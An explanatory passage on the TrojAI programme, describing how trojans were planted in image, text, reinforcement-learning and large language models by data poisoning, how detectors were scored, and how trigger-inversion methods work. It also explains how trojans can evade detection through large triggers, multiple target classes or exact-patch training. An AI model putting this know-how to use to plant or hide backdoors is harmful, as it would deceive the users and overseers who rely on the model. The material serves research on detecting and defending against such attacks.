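The first full round, in June 2020, used invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes 1,000 models for public release, and NIST held back another 200. Each model had to distinguish five signs, chosen from about 600, and had one of three standard architectures. NIST varied the weather, the viewing angle, and the sign's rotation and position so that the models could not succeed by memorising a few pictures.

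NIST planted the trojans by data poisoning. The trigger was a polygon of a single random colour with 3 to 12 sides, and it covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign. The poisoned images made up about 10% or about 50% of the target class. To learn which of these settings, or which architecture, made a trojan harder to detect, NIST plotted detectors' errors against each factor, but found no clear pattern.

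NIST required models in this round to be more than 99% accurate. If a network keeps misreading one class of sign, an inspector can't easily tell whether an attacker or poor training is to blame, and early detectors often flagged models that were merely inaccurate. Trojans also had to work. In the language-model round of April 2024, for instance, every trigger in a model needed an attack success rate above 95%. The evaluators had 28,235 models left over, more than they used, though many of these were simply not needed.

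NIST then split the models into three sets. It released the 1,000 training models to the public, each with its label (trojaned or clean) and some example images. It kept the 100 test models and 100 holdout models on its server. The holdout models guard against detectors being tuned to the test set. A team that submits a detector every 12 hours, and keeps whatever changes raise its score, gradually learns about the test models without seeing them. Its detector would then do worse on the holdout set.

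Teams don't receive the test models, so they submit their detectors to be run on them. A team packs its detector into a container, a single file with all the programs and libraries the detector needs, and shares it through Google Drive. NIST's server checks for new files about every ten minutes. It copies each one to a virtual machine, disconnects that machine from the network and runs the detector on every test model. For each model, the detector returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the model contains a trojan. The server then posts the scores on the public leaderboard.

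This arrangement is laborious for researchers, who normally watch their code run. Reese and colleagues defend it by arguing that a team with access to the test models could examine suspicious ones by eye, whereas the programme wanted automatic detection. It also matches the case of a buyer who runs a scanning tool without a trojan expert's help.

Each early round closed when the next one opened. From September 2022, NIST kept several leaderboards open at once and also ran each submission automatically on the training models (Majurski, 2022, *Leaderboard Updates*). A large gap between a detector's training and test scores would show that it had memorised its training models.

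### The models

By the end, the evaluators had built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them trojaned.

| Domain | Datasets | Models | Size (GB) | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 | Naming a traffic sign |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 | Locating every zebra in a photograph |
| Text, smaller models | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 | Judging whether a review is favourable |
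| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 | Following written instructions |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 | Steering an agent through a maze |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 | Recognising malware in a PDF file |

The smallest of these networks have only a few layers, and the largest have up to 9 billion parameters. Large language models account for 1% of the models and a quarter of the storage.

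### Kinds of trigger

A global trigger works on any input. If a red polygon is a global trigger for "speed limit", the model classifies any sign with the polygon on it as a speed limit sign. A class-conditional trigger works on only one class. For example, the polygon could make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs without changing how it classifies warning signs. To teach a model this distinction, the evaluators also put the polygon on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels.

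Class-conditional triggers make a detector's search longer. With five classes, a detector has five possible targets to try for a global trigger, but 20 source-target pairs for a class-conditional one. Some models contained as many as four triggers, and in some, a red polygon made the model give one wrong answer for a class while a blue polygon made it give a different wrong answer for the same class.

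The evaluators also made triggers depend on place and colour. A spatial trigger might work only at the bottom left of the sign, and a colour-dependent one only when the polygon is red. Other triggers, which the evaluators called "instagram-triggers", apply a filter, such as a sepia tint, to the whole picture. A detector that searches for a small patch with a large effect is poorly suited to finding these filters.

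Object detection allowed more kinds of attack. These models draw a box around each object and label it, so a trojan can delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example, the model misses a zebra with a patch on its side but still detects the rest of the herd. Other triggers affected every object of a class at once and could be placed anywhere in the background. The evaluators also used real overhead photographs, including one with a trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

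Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does, so the attacker poisons the rewards. In the LavaWorld rounds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava, and sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step t of at most T, it earns

R = 1 − 0.9·t/T

An agent that reaches the goal at step 20 of 100 receives a reward of 0.82, and one that steps into lava receives nothing. When the trigger is present, the evaluators reverse this and reward the agent for entering lava. After enough training with and without the trigger, the agent walks to the goal normally but into the lava when the trigger appears.

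The first LavaWorld trigger was a change to the numbers that encode the agent's view, which a real attacker could make only by tampering with the signal between sensor and network. The second version scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. Such a cross can occur by chance, though it rarely does, so an attacker needs only to arrange the surroundings. A later round moved closer to physical settings, with a simulated vehicle that steered into an obstacle when bystanders moved alongside or behind it in a set formation.

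In the malware rounds, a PDF classifier reads a list of 135 measurements of the file, such as its page count. An attacker could easily invent a combination that no actual PDF could have, so the evaluators kept only triggers that they could turn back into valid files. In the text rounds, the triggers were mostly words and phrases.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Whenever feasible, the evaluators trained each model from scratch, starting from different random weights. Two clean networks trained this way can classify signs equally well with quite different weights, so the changes a trojan makes are hard to pick out. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and changes it only slightly. Suppose a certain weight is 0.412 in the published source model, 0.413 in a clean fine-tuned copy and 0.431 in a trojaned one. An inspector with the source model can compare each copy with it and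 see that the weight changed 19 times as much in the trojaned copy. This comparison doesn't help when the models have no common starting point.

Weight analysis therefore does best on fine-tuned models. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion, which searches for an input that behaves like a trigger, worked better on models trained from scratch. They attribute this to the lack of a reference model, but that explains only why weight analysis struggles on those models.

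They also call training from scratch the more realistic test. This is debatable, because in their own example of an attack, someone downloads a model from the public repository Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it under a similar name. A buyer who recognised the original could download it too, which would make the trojan easier to detect. For the larger models, cost ruled out training from scratch. The object-detection rounds were among the first to start from published models, and all the large language models were fine-tuned.

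### Two ways of keeping score

The programme's first main metric was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to the probability it gave to the wrong answer. If the detector says that a model has a trojan with probability p, the penalty is

−ln(p) if the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

The detector's score is the average over all models, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives ln 2, or about 0.693.

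If a detector assigns a 0.9 probability that a clean model contains a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.3. If it assigns 0.999, the penalty is −ln(0.001) = 6.9, three times as large for the same mistake. At a probability of exactly 1, the penalty would be infinite.

Over a whole round, this scoring can rank a less accurate detector higher. A detector that is right about 95 models in 100 and always puts 99.9% probability on its answer scores 0.346, nearly all of it from the five errors. One that is right about only 90 but always puts 90% on its answer gets a lower score of 0.325, so it wins despite making twice as many mistakes. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, and such adjustments took up a good deal of time that could have gone into finding trojans.

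The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric for detection. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the trojaned model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Because only the order of the scores matters, a detector that gave every trojaned model 0.52 and every clean one 0.51 would have a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, even though its cross-entropy of 0.68 would be barely better than guessing.

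ROC-AUC is the fairer measure of whether a method can separate the two groups. It is less helpful to a buyer who has only one model, with no others to rank it against, and needs to know whether 0.515 is a high score. The detector's developers can work out a cut-off from labelled models, but it may be wrong for a different kind of model. The mitigation rounds used another score, fidelity, which combines the drop in a trojan's success rate with the accuracy the model keeps.

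To pass the first round, a submission needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score for guessing. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that three of the five submissions that had passed on the test set passed again on the holdout models, with ROC-AUCs from 0.92 to 0.97. The other two failed, with cross-entropies of about 0.40 and 0.41, though each had a ROC-AUC of about 0.89. NIST concluded that the teams as a whole had not overfitted the test set. With only 100 models, the margins of error were around 0.1, so the two failures are weak evidence of overfitting.

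Some of NIST's labels were also wrong. Because of a software bug, four training models and two test models labelled as trojaned contained no trigger. A faultless detector that gave each of those two test models a 1% chance of being trojaned would have had a cross-entropy of about 0.10 instead of 0.01.

### A rival test in 2022

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a contest similar to TrojAI, held in 2022 as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its detection track offered $50,000 and closed on 5 November, according to *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). The contest provided 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing, according to its rules in *Tracks*. The networks classified digits, small photographs or German traffic signs. Half contained trojans, triggered by either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. The main metric was ROC-AUC from the outset.

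Participants submitted their predictions instead of their software. This was far easier than building a container for NIST's server, but it meant that teams could study the test networks by hand. The organisers limited each team to five submissions on the test set, so teams could do little tuning by trial and error.

The organisers also deliberately made their trojans hard to find. They started from clean networks, fine-tuned the trojans in, and penalised changes that made the networks look less like clean ones. They also trained each network to respond to its exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. A carelessly made trojan often responds to random patches too, so a very simple detector can look for it by pasting random patches on images and checking whether the network's answers concentrate in one class.

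The competition's most original part was a track for attackers. Participants trained 200 trojaned digit classifiers with an average attack success rate of at least 97%, and the organisers ran several detectors on them. Each entry's score was the highest ROC-AUC that any detector achieved, and the lowest score won. In a final round, the winning trojans were tested against the methods from the detection track. In TrojAI, by contrast, the evaluators made all 27 datasets, and no attacker was offered a prize for defeating the leading detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that their work on advanced ones was limited. A good TrojAI score is therefore evidence that a detector works on trojans whose makers weren't trying very hard to evade it.

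The challenge was narrower than TrojAI in other respects. Its networks were small and all classified images, whereas TrojAI had already moved on to text and object detection. The challenge's 2023 edition turned to trojans in large language models (*Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, 2023).

### How far the scores carry

The first limitation of TrojAI's tests is that teams had labelled models to learn from, which a buyer with one suspicious model would not have. In the first round, a team could study 1,000 labelled models for the same task on which NIST would test its detector. The evaluators knew of this limitation and gave out fewer training models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned. Most teams adapted their methods to work with fewer models. Even so, most buyers could not get two suitable labelled models.

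Detectors trained with so much help tend to work well only on models like those they were trained on. The evaluators took detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all involved image classification, and ran each on the other rounds' models. Many did well on their own round and poorly on the others. One team, Perspecta with Purdue and Rutgers, improved, and its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and tolerably on the third. In the fourth round, the evaluators also compared scores on training, test and holdout models. Scores were often better on the training models, but test scores were not much better than holdout scores. Keeping the test models secret had evidently prevented overfitting to them, and the overfitting that did occur came from the training models, which NIST had released.

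NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that a score describes a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality. Quoting a TrojAI score as a method's accuracy ignores that warning.

Artificial triggers are another weakness of the tests. The evaluators could never have collected thousands of real trojaned models, and a polygon of flat colour on an invented traffic sign lets them control the trigger's size, shape and position. But a detector may learn to recognise the way NIST makes trojans. Textured patches, real photographs and the lava cross reduced this risk but did not remove it, since the same few organisations still designed everything. The entry rules also excluded trojans that worked only some of the time. Such trojans could be good enough for an attacker with many chances to use the trigger.

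The evidence is thinnest for large language models. The April 2024 round had 12 test models. If half were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and ranking a single pair in the wrong order would lower the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. The October 2024 detection round had a more useful test set of 136 models, but only 11 models for training. Reese and colleagues call their work on large language models introductory, and list larger models, reasoning models, AI agents and speech among the areas that need research.

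According to the final report, TrojAI also attracted fewer outside researchers than IARPA had hoped, though researchers elsewhere made good use of its datasets. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the programme's own teams had produced more than 150 publications, and that the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI, had used its data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning agents. These are fair points about the datasets, but they don't make up for the missing leaderboard entries, because outsiders with different ideas would have tested the methods harder.

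### Lessons and recommendations

The evaluators could plant trojans in nearly every kind of AI they tried. Adapting a detector from one kind to another was much harder and took the teams a lot of work each time, even when the underlying idea stayed the same. Within a single task, many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but they were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate (how large a step each update takes). A buyer often knows a model's architecture but rarely the learning rate used to train it. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' methods failed in different cases.

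Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They would combine this with checks on where data and models come from, filters on live inputs and continued monitoring. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hopes for a counterpart to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, and for something like antivirus software for models already in service.

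Single detectors transfer poorly, which is a strong reason to use several layers of defence. The results so far give less support for certification. A certifier would have to pass or fail one model at a time, often of a kind that no round covered, and the leaderboard was not designed to measure that. A certifier would also have little to calibrate against. Half of TrojAI's models had trojans, but when the programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The search can't show whether such trojans are rare or the detectors miss them.

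### The datasets after the programme

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds up to December 2024, and NIST has continued to release models that it once kept secret. It released the test models from the language-model mitigation round in its data series *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* on 26 August 2025. On 4 September it added the 144 holdout models from the object-detection round of August 2022. The test set from the October 2024 language-model detection round is also public, in a NIST record updated in September 2026. The leftover models are available too, with a warning that some may be badly trained.

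Researchers can now repeat the programme's tests without going through NIST's server, and they can study the weak trojans that the official rounds excluded. But these sets no longer work as blind tests, because a team can train a new detector on the former test models, deliberately or by accident. The detector's scores on those models will then be hard to compare with the scores from 2024. A new blind comparison would require new models and someone to keep them secret.

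## Detecting a trojan by reconstructing its trigger

A buyer who knew about the yellow square could have exposed the trojaned traffic sign classifier with one test. Trigger inversion tries to recover a trigger like this from the network itself. A program searches for a pattern that makes the network give the same answer to almost any input, then judges whether an attacker is likely to have planted it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Most of the programme's inversion methods build on one called Neural Cleanse, and each fixes a problem that made it fail.

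### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), reasoned from what a trigger does. If a trigger sends every image to class t, then the smallest change that sends every image to t can be no larger than the trigger. A class without a trojan has no such shortcut. A change that moves every image into it has to outweigh whatever each picture really shows, and that should take many more pixels. If δᵢ is the smallest change that sends all images to class i, and |T| is the size of the trigger, then

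δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every class i other than t

The first part follows from the definition of a trojan, at least for one that always works. The second part is only an expectation, based on attackers usually wanting a small trigger, and many of the method's failures result from relying on it.

To estimate δₜ, the program tries out stickers on clean images x, each described as before by a pattern p and a mask m. The mask may now take any value between 0 and 1, so the sticker can cover a pixel by 30%. No real sticker does that, but the search moves in small steps and could not jump from 0 to 1. For each class t, the program minimises, over m and p,

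loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p; θ), t) + λ·Σm

The first term is small when the network outputs t. The second sums the mask over all pixels to give the sticker's area, and λ sets the weight given to that area. The program adjusts only the sticker and keeps the parameters θ fixed. Wang and colleagues varied λ during the search so that the sticker shrank but still worked on more than 99% of the images.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the searches end with masks of these sizes:

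61, 58, 64, 70, 66, 59, 63, 68, 62, 12

The last class looks suspicious, and the program tests this by measuring how far its mask size lies from the median. The median size is 62.5. The distances from the median run from 0.5 to 50.5, and their median, the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 5.19. The last class lies 50.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 50.5/5.19, or about 9.7. This exceeds the threshold of 2, so the program flags the class as a trojan's target. It ignores unusually large masks, since they suggest only that a class is hard to reach.

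Medians matter here because an outlier shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation, which lowers its own score. The mask of 12 would reduce the mean to 58.3 and raise the standard deviation to about 16, so the same class would score only 2.9.

The program compares classes within one network, so the buyer doesn't need a reference model or a labelled collection of trojaned models. The program needs access to the network's parameters and some clean images.

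Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They had poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two came from the 2018 work on trojaning downloaded models and had triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. In one face network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the real target but also 23 classes that were not targets. Six networks are too few to estimate how often the method would fail on others.

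The recovered patterns did not always resemble the originals. In the traffic sign network, the search returned a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner as the attackers' 16-pixel square. In one of the 2018 networks, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311, appeared elsewhere in the image and looked quite different, but still activated the trojan. This fits the argument of Abad and colleagues in 2026 that many patterns can activate the same trojan. The mismatch does not harm detection, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the recovered trigger to repair the network.

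### When the search settles on the wrong pattern

A search by small steps stops where no small step improves the result, which may be far from the best answer. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows this on a network that classifies any small photograph containing a yellow rectangle as "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and what looked like a wing in the other 40%. The runs differed only in their random starting point. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar case, where the recovered trigger resembled an aeroplane. A wing does push images towards "airplane", but a mask large enough to hold one may be no smaller than the masks for other classes, so the airplane class may not stand out.

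Detection also depends on the number of clean images available. Liu, Lee and colleagues found that when triggers covered 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the trojaned networks with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class, which may well be all a buyer has.

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) first searches the network for a neuron that could carry the trojan. The program runs a clean image through the network and stops at one layer. It picks a neuron, holds the rest of the layer fixed, and raises or lowers that neuron's value while recording the score of every class. In the ABS paper's illustration, a picture of an aeroplane gives a neuron the value 20. When the program raises that value to 70, the score for "car" rises from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network's answer changes. Changing the value of the neuron beside it does not have this effect.

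Clean networks also contain influential neurons, such as one that responds to wheels. For each class, ABS therefore takes the smallest rise the neuron causes on any of the images, then subtracts the second-largest of these rises from the largest. A neuron that raises "car" by 5 and "truck" by 4.5 scores only 0.5, because it probably detects something that cars and trucks share. A neuron that raises only "car", by 3, scores 3.

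For each of the ten best candidate neurons, ABS searches for an input pattern that raises that neuron's activation without changing its neighbours' activations. This is hard to do with an ordinary feature, such as a wheel, because it excites many neurons at once. If adding the pattern to held-out images makes the network assign most of them to one class, ABS treats the network as trojaned.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, using one image per class. In most of the trojaned networks, the recovered trigger worked on every image, and the lowest success rate was 77%. Patterns from clean networks reached 80% in the worst cases, including one that resembled antlers and caused other animals to be classified as deer. The two ranges overlap only when different tasks are compared. The 77% trigger came from a network that detected traffic signs, and the best pattern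 from a clean network for that task reached 5%.

ABS assumes that a single neuron can set off the trojan and that the trigger works on inputs of every class. TrojAI's models did not always meet these assumptions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, measured an average accuracy of 69% for ABS over the first four rounds. In one trojaned model, the neuron linked to the trojan ranked 134th among the candidates, but ABS checked only ten. The paper shares several authors with the ABS paper, so the test did not come from a rival group.

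### Too many classes to search

Neural Cleanse needs one search per class for global triggers and one per source-target pair for class-conditional triggers. A network with N classes therefore needs N + N(N − 1) = N² searches, which is 529 for 23 classes. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model within 15 hours, whereas the second round of TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

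One shortcut is to run every search for a few steps and continue only with the classes whose masks are smallest. Wang and colleagues had used a similar shortcut to cut the scan of their 1,283-class face network from 5.2 hours to 1.3. On TrojAI's first four rounds, however, the shortcut was only 58% accurate, because the true target's mask often starts large and shrinks late. After the first steps, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70 of the 100 trojaned models sampled from each round.

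K-Arm keeps every search open and keeps deciding which one to continue. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones hardly tried. After two rounds on every candidate, the program picks one at random 30% of the time and otherwise continues the one with the highest score:

score = (first mask size − current mask size)/time spent + 100,000/current mask size

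The first term is larger for a mask that has been shrinking quickly, and the second is larger for one that is already small. Suppose one class's mask has shrunk from 3,000 to 2,500 in ten seconds, and another's from 1,200 to 1,190. The first class scores 50 + 40 = 90 and the second 1 + 84 = 85. K-Arm continues with the first class, although its mask is about twice as large and early selection would have dropped it.

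Shen and colleagues added two refinements, one of which discards unpromising candidate target classes before any search begins. Poisoned training images carry the target's label but still show their original subjects, so a trojaned network tends to give the target class a slightly raised score on clean images too. For a 1,000-class network, keeping only the classes with raised scores left 20 candidates. Over rounds two to four, average scanning time fell from 1,773 seconds to 138, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%.

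The other refinement runs each search in both directions. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can make the model mistake the first for the second, and another can do the reverse, even without a trojan. A trojan normally works in only one direction, so comparing the two searches helps distinguish it from these natural triggers. This check raised average accuracy to 89%. Purdue's later method Ex-Ray also addresses natural triggers.

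According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm takes 62 to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS. It ranked first on the leaderboard in the first and third rounds and second in the other two, with ROC-AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91. Even after the searches finished, the true target did not have the smallest mask in about 10% of the trojaned models.

### Scattered masks and unknown targets

A mask penalised for its area can still break into specks all over the picture. Such a pattern can work, but it looks more like the computed noise of an adversarial example than a sticker. In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) added a penalty for the number of separate pieces in the mask. Reese and colleagues call the method TopoTrigger.

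Counting pieces directly would not help a search that needs smooth slopes, so the method uses a tool called persistent homology. Picture the mask as a landscape under water, with its values as heights. As the water falls, each peak appears as an island, and islands later join when the ground between them emerges. When two join, the one with the lower peak ends. The penalty is

Σ (height at which an island appears − height at which it joins a higher one)²

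summed over all islands but the most prominent one. If the highest peak is 0.9, and two others appear at 0.6 and 0.5 and join at 0.2 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. The search can lower it by flattening the small peaks or by filling the gaps between them. Either way the mask becomes more compact, and it can still have any shape or size.

TopoTrigger also works without a list of target classes. It searches for a pattern that lowers the score of the correct class, whichever class the network then predicts, rather than steering images towards each class in turn. The new prediction is often not the trojan's target, so the program searches several times and favours patterns that differ from the earlier ones.

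This produces many candidate triggers, most of them meaningless. Hu and colleagues describe each by its colour, shape and effect on the network, and train a second network to predict from these descriptions whether a model is trojaned. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method needs labelled models to train on. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models.

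### Triggers that are not patches

A sepia filter changes nearly every pixel, and by a different amount in each photograph, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for a regularity in the network's internal activity instead. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a front part A, which turns the image into internal activity, and a back part B, which turns that activity into an answer. If a trigger works whatever the picture shows, they argue, then some neurons must take roughly the same values on all triggered images and override the others. Fixing those few values and leaving the rest free defines a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of possible activity.

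FeatureRE therefore applies the mask to neurons instead of pixels. With a = A(x), it minimises

loss(B((1 − m)·a + m·v), t)

where m selects the neurons and v holds the values they take. Left to itself, such a search could choose activity that no image would ever produce. So the program trains a small network F at the same time to alter real images, and sets v to the average activity that the altered images cause. It requires each altered image to stay close to the original, the selected neurons to behave alike on all of them, and the mask to cover no more than 5% of the activity. If the result sends more than 80% of images to t, the model counts as trojaned.

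The researchers compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 trojaned and 20 clean ones for each kind of trigger and ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping of the image | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Pattern that differs from image to image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm scored 50% on filters because it labelled all 40 networks clean. Its developers had said that filters were outside its scope, so this result is unsurprising, but a user who ran only K-Arm would get no warning about any of these networks.

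A year later the same group took a more general approach in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, though not necessarily of its pixels. For example, a program might convert the image into frequencies, replace some of them, and convert it back. UNICORN searches for the conversion, the mask and the pattern together. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers it recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. The search therefore finds working triggers in trojaned models, but this result does not measure how often an equally flexible search would find one in a clean model. More freedom to alter the input ought to make that easier.

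### Words instead of pixels

Gradient search depends on small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text needed another approach, because a small step from "film" towards "movie" doesn't produce a word. In the final report, Reese and colleagues describe two methods from the Purdue team that replace the unknown word with a mixture of all words.

PICCOLO represents the unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The program rewrites the model's first stage to accept such mixtures, inserts one into sample sentences, and adjusts the probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer. Words that end up with high probabilities are suspected trigger words. They may not form a working trigger, because a real trigger can be a phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of these words, without having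 to reconstruct the trigger. On 3,839 models it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, and it ranked first in the sixth and seventh rounds.

The weakness of mixtures is that the search may end with a little of everything, which corresponds to no word at all. DBS, the other method, controls this with a temperature T. It gives each word i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

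If three words have scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights at T = 5 are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, a nearly even blend. At T = 1 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.2 the first word has a weight of 0.99, so the mixture is almost a real word.

Starting at a low temperature fails because the search gets stuck on an ordinary word. DBS starts with blends and changes the temperature to narrow the search towards single words. The reasoning is that the true trigger should be the best solution at every temperature, so narrowing never excludes it. On 1,584 models from TrojAI's text rounds and 120 with stealthier trojans, DBS was more accurate than four other search methods, by up to 12 to 43% depending on the method.

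### Objects, and triggers in two parts

In object detection, an inversion program must set the trigger's position, which of many boxes it should affect and what the new label should be. Reese and colleagues put the average time for scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse at 50 hours per model in the first object-detection round, where the limit was ten minutes.

Purdue's ODSCAN narrows this search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to choose likely pairs of victim and target classes. It then places a trial patch near an object and, for a few steps, tries to change the label of every box to the target class at once. It keeps the boxes whose target-class confidence rises sharply and drops the others. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

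An attacker can also train an object detector to respond to one exact patch and ignore near copies, so an approximate reconstruction may work only 50 to 70% of the time. Patches that nobody planted can work more than half the time too, so the success rate alone may not be enough to identify a trojan. ODSCAN restricts its patches to polygons, which brings the reconstruction closer to the kind of trigger it is designed to find. It also measures the confidence of individual boxes alongside the success rate.

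In the February 2023 round, ODSCAN came first with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, about 21% ahead of the next team's method. In August 2022 it scored 0.951, just behind a customised version of itself. The 2023 result is more impressive because that round varied both the architecture and the dataset, while the 2022 round had two architectures and one dataset. However, ODSCAN's restriction to polygons suits TrojAI, where many triggers were polygons.

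A trojan in a model that answers questions about pictures can have two keys, one in the image and one in the question, and act only when both are present. A search through either input alone will miss it. TIJO, from SRI International, searches for both keys together. It looks for the image key in the features that the model extracts from detected objects, because it cannot trace back from those features to the pixels. TIJO raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a public collection of such models.

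### Scores across the rounds

The final report lists three teams' scores on 17 of the programme's 27 datasets. Some of the other ten tested mitigation rather than detection.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
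| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Objects, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Objects, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
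| Lava maze, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Randomised lava maze, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Purdue's scores on images and text stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 over nine rounds, although the tasks changed and the trojans became more varied. Results also depend heavily on how well the method is implemented. The Indiana team's August 2020 detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times that of a detector that always gives a probability of 0.5. It must have been wrong about many models while giving them probabilities close to 0 or 1.

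The perfect scores are weaker evidence for trigger inversion than they appear. For the lava mazes, SRI measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its actions, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge is not explicitly trigger inversion. For large language models, SRI's score came from measuring memorised text, and Purdue's came from BAIT, which reconstructs the target text instead of the trigger. Without these entries, the best results in the table are 0.99 for Android apps and 0.96 for object detection, and most are a little above 0.9. A detector that scores 0.91 still ranks a clean model as more likely to be trojaned than a trojaned one in 9% of pairs.

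### What inversion misses

A large trigger can escape detection because the method assumes that the target's mask will be abnormally small. In the ten-class example, the threshold of 2 corresponds to a mask of about 52, so a trojan whose smallest working mask measured 53 would go undetected. How large a trigger has to be to escape depends on the other classes. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face network with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in the digit network with ten. On ten classes of small photographs, Liu, Lee and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger covered more than 6% of the image. Attackers have less reason to keep a trigger small than one might expect, since nobody sees it until the attack.

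Detection is also harder when several classes are targets, for the same reason. If the four next-smallest masks in the example had also shrunk to 12, half of the classes would be infected, the median would fall to 37.5, and the index of each infected class would be 0.7. The searches would have found all five triggers, but the comparison would flag none of them. In the traffic sign network of Wang and colleagues, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had trojans, even though the search still recovered every trigger and a person could have spotted them by eye.

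When several triggers target the same class, the comparison works, but the search returns only one trigger. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target, and a single run found only one of them, which is enough to reject a model but not to repair it.

Computing time limits what a buyer can check, even with the faster methods. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan of a face network with 2,622 classes would take up to 17 days. K-Arm scanned thousand-class networks for class-conditional triggers in about 4,000 seconds each, whereas Neural Cleanse needed about two weeks. But each new kind of trigger adds another search, so someone who suspects patches, filters and warping has to run a search for each.

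Finally, attackers can prepare for inversion. The Indiana researchers analysed what makes a trojan detectable by measuring how far the trojaned model's behaviour departs from its legitimate task. In their analysis, this distance is greater when a slightly altered trigger still works and when the trojan has side effects on clean inputs. This suggests that carelessly made trojans are easier to find.

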